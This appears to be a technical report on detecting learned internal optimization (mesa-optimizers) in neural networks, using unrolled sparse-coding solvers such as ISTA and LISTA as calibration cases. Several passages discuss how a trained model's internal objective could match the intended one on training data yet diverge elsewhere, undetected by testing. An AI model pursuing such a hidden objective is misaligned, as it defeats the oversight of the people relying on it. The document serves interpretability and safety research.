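# How to detect iterative optimization inside trained neural networks, using what is known about unrolled solvers

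## Iterative algorithms and the networks made from them

An iterative optimization algorithm solves a problem by starting with a rough estimate and improving it in repeated steps. A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output using trained weights. Since 2010, engineers have used this similar structure to build networks by turning an algorithm's steps into layers and then training the weights on data. The result is called an unrolled (or "unfolded") network, and its designers know which algorithm it came from.

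Nobody has that knowledge for an ordinary trained network. A language model or a game-playing program gets its weights from training alone. Training may have produced a procedure that searches step by step for a good answer each time the network processes an input, or it may have produced a direct mapping from inputs to answers. Both can give the same outputs, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to look inside the network. Researchers can check their tests on unrolled networks, which are built from a known optimizer. A test that cannot find the optimizer there is unlikely to be much use on a network of unknown design.

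*Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on unrolled networks, distinguishes optimization for learning from optimization for inference. Learning usually happens once and adjusts the weights until the network does well on a dataset. Optimization for inference runs again for every input, with the weights fixed, and produces the answer for that input. This report is about detecting the second kind, which would run during the forward pass, the single trip of an input through the layers.

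### The Lasso problem and ISTA

An iterative optimizer minimizes an objective, a function that scores each candidate answer, with lower scores for better answers. The current candidate is called the iterate. An update rule turns one iterate into the next, and the step size sets how far each update moves it. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. For the algorithms in this section, the fixed points are the minima of the objective, so the iterate stops changing at the solution.

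The simplest case is gradient descent,

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − t ∇E(zₖ),

where zₖ is the iterate after k steps, E is the objective, ∇E is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and t is the step size. If the process runs until it settles, a sensible t affects only the speed. If it stops after a fixed number of steps, as Shlezinger and colleagues point out, the step size affects the answer as well.

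The problem behind the first unrolled network is sparse coding. Given an input vector x and a dictionary W, a matrix whose columns are building blocks, the task is to find a vector of coefficients z, most of them zero, such that Wz comes close to x. The Lasso objective expresses both wishes in one number:

E(z) = ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, times a penalty λ. A penalty on squares is 1 for an answer with a single coefficient of 1 but only 0.5 for an answer with two coefficients of 0.5, so it favors spreading the coefficients over many columns. A penalty on absolute values is the same for both answers. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) makes the general point that moving from squares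 to absolute values penalizes coefficients below 1 more and those above 1 less. It also proves that an iterative thresholding scheme converges for this kind of problem.

That scheme, in its now standard form, is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm:

zₖ₊₁ = soft(zₖ + (1/L) Wᵀ(x − Wzₖ), λ/L), with soft(v, θ) = sign(v) · max(|v| − θ, 0).

The term x − Wzₖ is the residual, the difference between the input and its current reconstruction. Multiplying it by Wᵀ measures how well each column of W matches the residual, and the algorithm adjusts each coefficient accordingly, which is a gradient step on the squared error. L is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW and measures how sharply the squared error can curve. A step size of 1/L is small enough that the gradient step doesn't increase this error. The absolute-value term has no gradient at zero, so ISTA handles it separately by soft-thresholding,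 which moves every coefficient toward zero by λ/L and sets any that would cross zero to zero.

For example, suppose the dictionary has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input is (1, 0) and λ = 0.1. The input equals the first column but also overlaps with the second. WᵀW has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so L = 1.6 and the threshold is 0.0625.

At (0, 0), the residual is the whole input, and its inner products with the two columns are 1 and 0.6. Dividing these by 1.6 gives (0.625, 0.375), and thresholding gives the first estimate, (0.5625, 0.3125). This estimate reconstructs the input as (0.75, 0.25), leaving a residual of (0.25, −0.25), whose inner products with the columns are 0.25 and −0.05. Dividing these by 1.6, adding them to the first estimate and thresholding gives the second estimate, (0.656, 0.219).

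| Step | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 0.887 | 0 | 0.0951 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.095 |

The second coefficient jumps at first because its column resembles the input, then falls as the first column accounts for more of the input. It reaches exactly zero at the eighth step. The point (0.9, 0) is a fixed point because the gradient step moves the estimate to (0.9625, 0.0375) and thresholding returns it to (0.9, 0).

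The last column of the table falls steadily because ISTA never raises its objective, as Beck and Teboulle (2009) showed in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*. They also showed that after k steps the objective is at most L‖z₀ − z*‖²/(2k) above its minimum, where z* is the solution. In the example, this bound is 0.324 after two steps, while the actual gap is 0.030. The bound is loose here, but ISTA is slow on harder problems. To speed it up, Beck and Teboulle proposed FISTA, which takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current iterate, in the direction of the last move. Its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k². On a blurred test photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective after 100 iterations than ISTA did after 1,000.

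A side effect of this speed is that FISTA is not a descent method. Its objective can go up on some steps, as Tibshirani notes in *Proximal Gradient Descent (and Acceleration)*. FISTA also needs the last two iterates to compute the next one. A test that expects an optimizer to improve at every step, or to store only its current estimate, could therefore miss one.

### From ISTA to LISTA

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted sparse codes quickly enough for real-time image recognition, where even FISTA's few dozen iterations per image patch cost too much. Their starting point was a regrouping of the ISTA formula:

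zₖ₊₁ = soft(Wₑx + Szₖ, θ), with Wₑ = Wᵀ/L, S = I − WᵀW/L and θ = λ/L.

In this form, a step of ISTA consists of a matrix multiplication, an addition and a simple nonlinear function, just like a neural network layer. For the two-column dictionary, Wₑx is (0.625, 0.375) and S has the rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375). The negative entries make the coefficients compete, so when one is active, it pushes the other down.

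Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of steps in advance, laid them out as layers, and learned Wₑ, S and the thresholds θ instead of computing them from the dictionary. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. For each training patch, they first computed the optimal code with coordinate descent, another iterative method for the same problem, and then adjusted the weights to reduce the squared distance between the network's output and that code. Training therefore measured error only at the last layer and did not require the intermediate layers to lower the Lasso objective.

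The experiments used patches of 10 × 10 pixels from natural photographs and dictionaries of 100 and 400 columns. The baseline was a trained encoder that applied one matrix and then one thresholding. This is an amortized solution, a learned mapping directly from problem to answer with no successive estimates. Its average squared error was 3.29 with 100 columns and 4.82 with 400. One iteration of LISTA reduced the error to 1.50 and 2.45, and seven iterations reduced it to 0.52 and 1.62. The two-column example shows the baseline's weakness. An encoder that matches the input against each column and subtracts 0.1 returns (0.9, 0.5), because it computes each coefficient separately even though the first already accounts for the input.

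Gregor and LeCun compared LISTA's speed with that of FISTA, which converges faster than plain ISTA. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with a dictionary of 100 columns, and 35 with 400 columns. They concluded that LISTA is roughly 20 times faster for approximate solutions, but gave no figure for ISTA itself. The gain is somewhat smaller than it sounds, for two reasons. First, their count starts after an initial thresholding, so a one-iteration LISTA contains two thresholdings. Second, multiplying by S takes more computation than a FISTA step when the dictionary has many more columns than the input has pixels, although removing about 80% of the entries in S raised the error only modestly, from about 1.6 to 2.0.

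LISTA, a truncated copy of the slow algorithm ISTA, can beat the faster FISTA. Gregor and LeCun explained that LISTA only has to work for inputs like those it met in training, while ISTA and FISTA have to work for any input. Moreau and Bruna (2016) similarly note that the classical methods are optimal in their class but do not use the structure of the particular problem or the distribution of inputs. Unlike those methods, LISTA is not guaranteed to approach the true solution if it runs for more steps than it had in training. A network that began as an optimizer may therefore no longer have the fixed point that made it an optimizer.

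### Tied and untied layers

In the original LISTA, every layer uses the same matrix S. This weight tying keeps the network close to an algorithm that repeats one step. In an untied network, each layer has its own matrices. Shlezinger and colleagues present LISTA in this untied form, so the name now covers both designs. Hershey, Le Roux and Weninger (2014) argued in *Deep Unfolding* that untying is the critical step. They reasoned that training with tied parameters only tunes the original model, whereas untied layers can carry out a wider range of computations and include the original as a special case. Their untied network for removing noise from speech was competitive with conventional networks while using a tenth of the parameters.

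However, *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead*, a 2022 paper on variants of LISTA, notes that untying the layers makes the number of matrix entries grow in proportion to the number of layers, which increases the need for training data and time. For 100 pixels and 400 columns, a tied LISTA has about 200,000 parameters at any depth, while an untied one with seven layers has 1.4 million.

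For detection, the more serious problem is that a trained unrolled network may no longer be running the original algorithm. The review *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) holds that one can read such a network as the original algorithm with better parameters. But Shlezinger and colleagues write that if each layer has its own parameters and nothing ties them to a common problem, the network performs a sequence of transformations inspired by optimization, and different layers may in effect serve different objectives. Their caution seems right, since training can break the relation between the matrices even inside a single layer. In ISTA, the matrices Wₑ and S both come from one dictionary W, so that S = I − WₑW (an example of weight coupling), but LISTA learns them separately. However, *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) showed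 for a large class of such networks that if they converge to the Lasso solution, their last layers are ISTA with learned step sizes.

### Residual networks and transformers

Most deep networks have no dictionary and no thresholds, but many share one feature with ISTA. In a residual network each layer computes a change and adds it to what came in:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ).

Here hₗ is the running state before layer l, and fₗ is what the layer computes. *Loopback Transformer* (2026), which credits this design to a 2016 paper by He and colleagues, writes the state at any depth as the initial state plus the sum of all updates so far. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use this design. They keep a vector for each piece of text and alternate between attention blocks, which carry information between positions, and small networks that process each position separately. Both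 add their output to the running state.

ISTA also updates its state by adding to it. Tibshirani writes its step as the old iterate minus the step size times a "generalized gradient", which includes the effect of thresholding. In the two-column example, the second step adds (0.094, −0.094) to the state and the third adds (0.070, −0.070). But one can write any function f as z + (f(z) − z), so a residual network's additive form is not by itself evidence that the network is an optimizer.

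Standard transformers also differ from LISTA in ways that complicate the search. LISTA receives the input again at every layer, through the term Wₑx. In a standard transformer the input enters only once, before the first layer, so the running state has to hold both the problem and any estimate of its solution. Any such estimate may take up only a small part of a state with thousands of dimensions.

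*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) observes that the running state grows as updates accumulate, so each new update becomes smaller relative to the total. On a graph of relative change by depth, this could be mistaken for convergence, although it results from addition alone. Some newer models carry several running states in parallel and mix them with learned weights. Most interpretability methods assume a single running state and do not transfer directly to these models, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies them.

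### The question for networks nobody designed as solvers

Suppose training had produced something like ISTA inside a transformer, with no designer to label the parts. Going by the two-column example, a researcher who decoded the state at successive layers might find (0.5625, 0.3125), then (0.656, 0.219) and so on, each a better answer to the same problem than the last. The layers involved should apply nearly the same function. Once the estimate has reached (0.9, 0), further steps should leave it there, and if the researcher pushes it to (0.9, 0.2), it should return to (0.9, 0). The process should also minimize some objective function, which the researcher should be able to use to predict where the estimate ends up when the input changes.

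None of these traces is conclusive. Answers can improve with depth because later layers have more features to work with. Layers can repeat a step that optimizes nothing, and a state can stop changing for reasons unrelated to any meaningful objective. Conversely, an untied LISTA is derived from an optimizer but may still fail a test for repetition. The practical problem is to find combinations of traces that an optimizer would leave and a direct mapping would not.

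The objective is the most valuable of the traces for safety because it supports predictions about inputs nobody has tried. In the toy problem, the solver settles on a first coefficient of 0.9, although a coefficient of 1 would reproduce the input perfectly. An observer who saw only the early outputs might blame the shortfall on too few steps. Someone who knew the objective would see that more steps cannot help, because the penalty lowers the answer to 1 − λ for this input whenever λ is below 1. The solver is working correctly, but its objective differs slightly from what its user wants.

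Such gaps are normal in engineering. A solver's objective is typically a surrogate for the real goal, as Shlezinger and colleagues say, but an engineer chose that surrogate and can inspect it. Nobody chose the objective of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes for an objective represented inside it. Training favors weights that give good results on the training data, and an internal objective could match the intended one on all of that data but differ elsewhere. Testing on familiar inputs would not reveal the difference, and a stronger internal search would only optimize the wrong objective more effectively. If researchers could read the objective out of the network, they could compare it with the intended one before anyone relied on the system.

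How widely this argument applies depends on whether real networks contain a single, stable objective that can be read. Even an untied LISTA may lack one. Networks with no internal search can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, so finding no search would not show that a network is safe.

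## State which kind of optimization is being looked for

The claim that a trained network "optimizes" can mean that it refines a list of coefficients, that it compares possible chess moves, or that it has simply learned good answers. These do not all leave the same traces, so a researcher has to say which one they mean before choosing a test.

### Three definitions of optimization

Most discussion of this question in AI safety starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training fits the definition because it searches over weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network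 also fits, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

Whether a system counts as an optimizer under this definition depends on the algorithm inside it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing. One can construct an objective for almost anything after the fact, such as "behaving like a bottle cap", but saying that the cap maximizes this objective would predict nothing new.

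The meaning of "represented explicitly" is less clear. ISTA never computes the value of the Lasso objective, so a definition that required storing this value would exclude a textbook optimizer. A more workable reading is that the objective determines each update and that a researcher could recover the objective from the computation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

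In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer.

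The program doesn't reach the same minimum from every initial estimate, although Flint says the estimate can be any number. With the step size of 0.001 in Flint's code, overwriting the estimate with −1 sends the program to −1.414, the objective's other minimum. Overwriting it with 30 makes each step overshoot further than the last. A failure to recover may therefore mean only that the estimate was changed too much.

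Flint's definition suggests a test, but it also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that the definition is harder to apply inside a network. An image classifier narrows a huge variety of images, layer by layer, to one of a few classes, so its internal states also move toward a small target. To avoid counting this as optimization, a researcher can hold the input fixed and vary the internal state. A solver should then reach the same answer from many different states.

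In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that "optimization" covers two things. A selection process can try out options, get feedback on each and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt, and each move affects which moves are possible later. A controller doesn't have to represent its objective anywhere. Many systems combine the two. For example, a chess program controls the course of a game, but it selects each move by searching.

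The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. ISTA is also selection, because its intermediate estimates have no effect outside the computation. The definition excludes a safety risk, since a network could act as a skilled controller and steer toward a harmful result without any internal search.

### Four hypotheses and their predictions

In gradient-like refinement, the network holds a continuous estimate and improves it in steps, as ISTA does. If a researcher moves the solution of the two-column example from (0.9, 0) to (0.9, 0.2), the next step gives (0.825, 0.05), and later steps complete the return. The first coefficient drops even though the researcher changed only the second, because raising one coefficient lowers the other at the next step. Finding this path in a network would be much stronger evidence of gradient-like refinement than finding only that the state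 returned.

Discrete search over plans should look different, because there is nothing halfway between two chess moves. The network would hold several candidates, work out where each leads and compare the results. The leading candidate could change abruptly from one layer to the next. Extra steps would mainly let the network look further ahead. Lowering the leading candidate's score should make the network choose the runner-up.

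A network can also repeat a step that doesn't optimize any objective. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. It solved 99.7% of trees it had not seen in training. The model starts at the leaf, and each layer after the first can look up the current node's parent, so the model climbs one level per layer. Each node has only one parent, so the step has no alternatives to score. If a researcher replaced the current node with another, the next layer should climb from the wrong node.

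The remaining possibility is an amortized solution, so called because the computation spent on training is spread over many problems, and each answer then takes little compute. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) distinguishes fully amortized models, which map a problem to a solution without accessing the objective, from semi-amortized models, which do access it, usually in repeated steps. Amos lists unrolled ISTA as semi-amortized, so for detection, only a fully amortized model counts as a direct mapping. In one of Amos's examples, a fully amortized model took 0.4 milliseconds to produce solutions that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch at the same quality.

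| Hypothesis | Intermediate states | Weights | Extra steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-like refinement | An estimate of the answer that mostly improves | A similar update in each layer | The estimate approaches a fixed point and stays there | A pushed estimate returns to the same answer |
| Discrete search | Several candidates, with their consequences or scores | Repeated operations that generate and compare candidates | The network looks further ahead | Lowering the leader's score promotes the runner-up |
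| Repetition without an objective | Partial results that advance in regular steps | A similar update in each layer | The state may settle, cycle or run past the answer | A changed partial result usually carries through to later steps |
| Amortized solution | Features of the problem, with an answer perhaps only near the end | Different operations in different layers | No benefit, and possibly damage | A change carries through or fades, with no systematic return |

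These are predictions for pure cases. A LISTA network with untied weights may not match the weights entry in the first row, and a step without an objective can still pull the state back to a fixed point. Real systems can also be mixtures. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), an essay from the company Conjecture, notes that the Go program AlphaGo uses learned guesses to guide an explicit search.

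The essay also predicts that a direct optimizer, which works out each new problem on the spot, can keep finding good answers to unfamiliar problems if it has enough computation, while an amortized model depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes. Good results on unfamiliar problems are therefore useful evidence of direct optimization. Poor results are less informative, since LISTA takes successive steps but is also tuned to its training inputs.

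### Whether the optimizer would be in one place

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that researchers should not expect to find a separate optimizer module in a transformer. They compare current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move, and so searches little and relies on heuristics shaped by years of searching. They expect networks to use a similar mixture of heuristics and fragments of search.

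Their main argument is that a clean search algorithm would use a transformer's layers inefficiently. An algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible lines of play, repeats the same operation. A standard transformer can't send its state back through the same layer, so it would need a copy of the operation in each layer. If n layers allowed only n steps of search, heuristics would probably do better with the same space. Networks can also represent and compute many things at once (a property called superposition), which favors merging steps over keeping them separate.

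Hobbhahn and Peigné therefore predict that a network trained on small knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, will not rediscover dynamic programming, the standard method of building the answer from solutions to smaller problems. A commenter disagreed, expecting the network to learn the method if it had enough layers. The commenter also argued that superposition supports the opposite conclusion, since a layer that can do many things at once has room for a copy of a useful operation.

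The tree-climbing transformer supports this reply. Its layers have separate weights, yet several of them learned nearly the same operation. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. They swapped the output of each layer's attention head between trees that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

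On longer paths, however, the model looks more like what Hobbhahn and Peigné expect. It climbs from several nodes in parallel and merges the partial paths. When that is not enough, it checks whether the current node's children are leaves. The experiment shows that untied layers can implement repeated steps, but the repeated step has no objective and the model also relies on shortcuts.

A network may be a mesa-optimizer even if it has no separate optimizing module. Hubinger and colleagues warned against taking the term to mean a subsystem or an agent inside the network. In LISTA, for example, the optimizer is the whole sequence of layers rather than any single layer. Some separation is more likely in a general-purpose search. NicholasKees and janus argue that a search that can pursue many different targets has to receive the target as an input, so the target is separate from the machinery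 that does the searching.

How far heuristics can replace search also depends on how varied the problems are. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which training has P units of optimization to spend on N kinds of problem, each requiring a different strategy. Building an internal search of strength x costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the N kinds, so each kind receives

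(P − f(x))/N + x.

Strengthening a network's internal search is worthwhile as long as one more unit of search takes less than N units of training, where N is the number of different kinds of problem the network faces. Internal search is therefore more likely in networks that face very diverse problems, although this theoretical model assumes that strategies for different problems have nothing in common.

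### What a limited number of layers allows

A more basic objection is that a forward pass has a fixed length. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) argues that a network can therefore only approximate a search of unbounded duration, using a series of heuristics, so there is no sharp line between searching and following heuristics. The essay tries to define search broadly enough to include random generation with pruning, gradient descent and binary search, but concludes that this definition is too broad to guide detection. It suggests looking for substeps instead, such as generating, evaluating and eliminating options. It also warns that a search may have no consistent objective, in which case finding the search would not reveal what the network is optimizing for.

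Taking only a finite number of steps doesn't rule out iterative optimization. Every program that finishes takes a finite number of steps, and ISTA stopped after eight steps is still ISTA. Researchers can test whether a network has learned a truncated algorithm or a collection of heuristics by giving it more steps, since only the algorithm's output should keep improving.

A single layer can also cover more than one step of search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers to pick the next point on a path through a network of one-way links. For each point, the trained model stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so ten doublings would cover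 about a thousand links. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for a transformer designed to look ahead before each move.

In practice, the transformers learned to search reliably only when Saparov and colleagues removed shortcuts from the training data. A model trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. According to the 2026 paper, its construction is exact up to a fixed distance, whereas large trained models appear to search approximately. A network of finite depth can therefore do exact search on problems that fit within that depth, but not open-ended search.

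A language model can get around this limit by writing text and reading it back in later forward passes. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats an optimizer spread over several passes as a separate possibility. A test that examines one pass at a time could miss such an optimizer.

### A hypothesis specific enough to fail

Vague hypotheses make negative results hard to interpret. As NicholasKees and janus observe, a researcher who finds no candidate solutions in a network has only shown that it doesn't store them in a format the chosen method can detect. A usable hypothesis should therefore name the space being searched, the iterate and its location, the update, the objective and the layers involved. For an eight-layer network that solves the two-column ISTA example, it would look like this:

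| Part of the hypothesis | Two-column example |
|---|---|
| Search space | All pairs of real numbers (z₁, z₂) |
| Iterate | The two numbers that each layer outputs after thresholding, starting from (0, 0) |
| Update | z ← soft(Wₑx + Sz, 0.0625), where Wₑ has rows (0.625, 0) and (0.375, 0.5), and S has rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375) |
| Objective | ½‖x − Wz‖² + 0.1‖z‖₁, where W has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) |
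| Layers | Layers 1 to 8, with one update in each |

This is enough to predict the network's response to a new input, such as (0, 1). The objective has its minimum at (−0.5, 1). The first coefficient is negative, even though the input has no overlap with the first column, because a negative amount of that column cancels the horizontal part of the second. The first layer should output (0, 0.44), the second (−0.10, 0.60) and the eighth (−0.43, 0.93), and further repetitions of the update should bring the estimate to the minimum. If the network instead returns (0, 0.7), as an encoder that matches each column separately would, the hypothesis is wrong.

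## Calibrate the tests on networks built from a known solver

The hypothesis in the last section listed every weight of an eight-layer ISTA network, but a trained network is unlikely to match that list because training changes the weights. Before looking for a solver in a network of unknown design, a researcher needs to know which features of ISTA's weights remain or return when a network built from ISTA is trained. Two groups have proved that certain relations between the weights must appear in the deep layers, and have checked them in trained networks. Their relations differ because they trained their networks for different goals.

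### What coupling means for one layer

When ISTA is written as a layer, soft(Wₑx + Sz, θ), its two matrices obey the coupling relation

S = I − WₑW,

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-column example, WₑW has the rows (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.625). Subtracting it from the identity gives (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375), which is indeed S. Training is free to break this relation in LISTA.

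With coupling, the layer can be rewritten as soft(z + Wₑ(x − Wz), θ). Apart from thresholding, it changes the estimate only in response to the residual, so an estimate that reproduces the input exactly does not change. Suppose training changed both entries of −0.375 in S to −0.2. For the input (1, 0), the layer would then turn the perfect estimate (1, 0) into (1, 0.175) before thresholding. The coupling gap, which is the difference between S and I − WₑW, therefore determines how much error a layer adds to a perfect estimate.

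*Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to derive coupling for a related network whose layers share the same weights and use hard thresholding, which keeps the k largest coefficients unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The derivation requires every signal with at most k nonzero coefficients to be a fixed point. If a signal z* produced the input, then x = Wz*, and the layer computes (S + WₑW)z* before thresholding. Hard thresholding doesn't alter the coefficients it keeps, so those must already match z*. That holds for all such signals only if S + WₑW = I, which leaves Wₑ free.

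### Networks trained to recover a signal

LISTA's soft-thresholding shrinks every coefficient it keeps, so the argument needs another step. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) supplies that step for networks with separate weights in every layer. The networks in that paper had to recover the sparse signal z* that produced the input, which is a different goal from solving the Lasso. In the two-column example, the signal (1, 0) produces the input (1, 0), but the Lasso solution for that input is (0.9, 0).

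Chen and colleagues considered a network with unlimited depth and noiseless inputs. The signals have bounded coefficients, of which at most s are nonzero, where s is at least 2. Suppose the layers' outputs converge to the true signal at a common rate for all such signals, and the matrices S stay bounded. Then, as depth increases,

S − (I − WₑW) → 0 and θ → 0.

(The paper writes W₁, W₂ and A for Wₑ, S and W.)

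The proof looks at a layer so deep that its incoming and outgoing estimates are both almost equal to z*. Soft-thresholding moves each active coefficient toward zero by θ, so for the active coefficients

(S + WₑW − I)z* ≈ θ sign(z*).

If the signal doubles, the left side doubles, but the right side stays the same because the signs have not changed. The two sides can match at both signal strengths only if both are close to zero. A coupling gap could therefore compensate for thresholding at one signal strength but not at another. If it added back the 0.0625 that thresholding removes from a coefficient of 1, it would add 0.125 to a coefficient of 2, where thresholding still removes only 0.0625. This argument applies to every pair of active coefficients, so it covers every entry of the matrix.

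To check the result, Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer LISTA with free weights to recover 500 unknown coefficients from 250 measurements. Each coefficient had a 10% chance of being nonzero. The coupling gap and the threshold both fell toward zero with depth, although nothing in the architecture required it.

The training method may have helped, because Chen and colleagues trained the network one layer at a time, so every layer had to produce an estimate of the signal. The original LISTA training did not require this. The starting weights also matter. Xin and colleagues note that earlier learned solvers started from the original algorithm's weights. A network that starts as ISTA has no coupling gap before training, so a small gap afterward may mean only that training changed little. Anyone calibrating the test should measure the gap before and after training.

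Coupling doesn't seem to make the network less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that, for signals with at most s nonzero coefficients and s small enough, some choice of coupled weights and thresholds brings the error at layer k below sBe⁻ᶜᵏ, where B is the largest allowed coefficient and c is a positive constant. The proof doesn't cover the test signals, which had about 50 nonzero coefficients, because it allows at most 11 for a 250 × 500 dictionary. On those signals, a network with coupling built in still matched the final accuracy of free LISTA, and its intermediate layers were more accurate.

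The vanishing thresholds make the objective harder to infer. In ISTA the threshold is λ/L, so a researcher who knows L can calculate the penalty λ. In Chen and colleagues' construction, each layer's threshold is proportional to the largest error that can remain at that depth. They interpret such a sequence as a series of Lasso problems with different penalties, in which a large penalty first gives fast but rough progress and smaller ones then make the estimate accurate. A researcher who inferred λ separately from each layer would find a different objective at each depth, and none of them would be the training objective.

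### Networks trained to minimize the Lasso

Ablin and colleagues used the Lasso objective itself as the training loss. Their network needed no correct answers, since the loss was simply the average value of the objective at the network's output. They built coupling into each layer:

soft(z + αVᵀ(x − Wz), βλ).

Here V is a learned matrix of the same shape as the dictionary W, α is a step size and β scales the threshold. Setting V = W and α = β = 1/L gives ISTA.

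Their theorem assumes that these parameters converge with depth and that the network's outputs converge to Lasso solutions at a common rate for all inputs whose largest absolute inner product with a dictionary column is 1. Under these assumptions, αV equals βW in the limit. Substituting this into the layer gives soft(z + βWᵀ(x − Wz), βλ), which is an ISTA step with a learned step size β.

The proof depends on the residual left at a Lasso solution. Its inner product with any active column has size λ. In the two-column example, the residual at (0.9, 0) is (0.1, 0), and its inner product with the first column is 0.1. If the layer is to leave this solution in place, its correction must exactly cancel the thresholding. Writing v₁ for the first column of V and r for the residual, the requirement is

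α v₁ᵀr = βλ.

With r = (0.1, 0), the first entry of v₁ has to be β/α. If the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02), the Lasso solution is still (0.9, 0), but the residual becomes (0.1, 0.02). The thresholding has not changed, so the second entry of v₁ must be zero, which makes v₁ a multiple of (1, 0), the first column of the dictionary. The general proof does the same for every column, using small changes to the input perpendicular to that column, and extends the result by continuity to layers that only approach this limit.

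Ablin and colleagues illustrated the theorem by training a 40-layer network on 1,000 inputs, using a random 10 × 20 dictionary. The paper gives the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.05 in another. The difference between αV and βW approached zero in the deep layers.

Coupling was built into this experiment, so it tested whether V aligns with the dictionary but not whether free matrices would become coupled. The doubling argument suggests that they would, at least if the inputs vary in strength. Increasing a signal's active coefficients raises the corresponding coefficients of the Lasso solution by the same amounts, as long as the same columns stay active with the same signs. The threshold stays the same, so a coupling gap could not compensate for the threshold at every strength.

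### Why the training goal changes the weights

The results differ because the two goals leave different residuals at the correct answer. The true signal reproduces a noiseless input exactly, so the residual is zero and Wₑ can take many forms. The threshold must go to zero, or it would shrink the correct answer. A Lasso solution leaves a nonzero residual, which Wₑ must convert into exactly the amount that thresholding removes. Only a multiple of Wᵀ does this for every input.

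| Property of the deep layers | Trained to recover the signal | Trained to minimize the Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| S = I − WₑW | Free matrices approach it | Built into the tested network |
| Threshold | Falls to zero | Approaches the step size times λ |
| Wₑ | Not determined by the dictionary | Approaches a multiple of Wᵀ |
| Correct output for the input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |

*ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the freedom in Wₑ to calculate the weight matrix from the dictionary, without training data, so the network learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer. Each column of the matrix has an inner product of 1 with its own dictionary column, and its inner products with the other dictionary columns are as small as possible overall. A 16-layer network with 250 measurements and 500 coefficients then has 32 learned numbers, compared with about 6 million for free LISTA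 and about 2 million for coupled LISTA. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes an intermediate design, TiLISTA, which couples the matrices and learns a single one for all layers, apart from a scale factor for each. It would have about 125,000 learned numbers. ALISTA still recovered signals about as well as LISTA.

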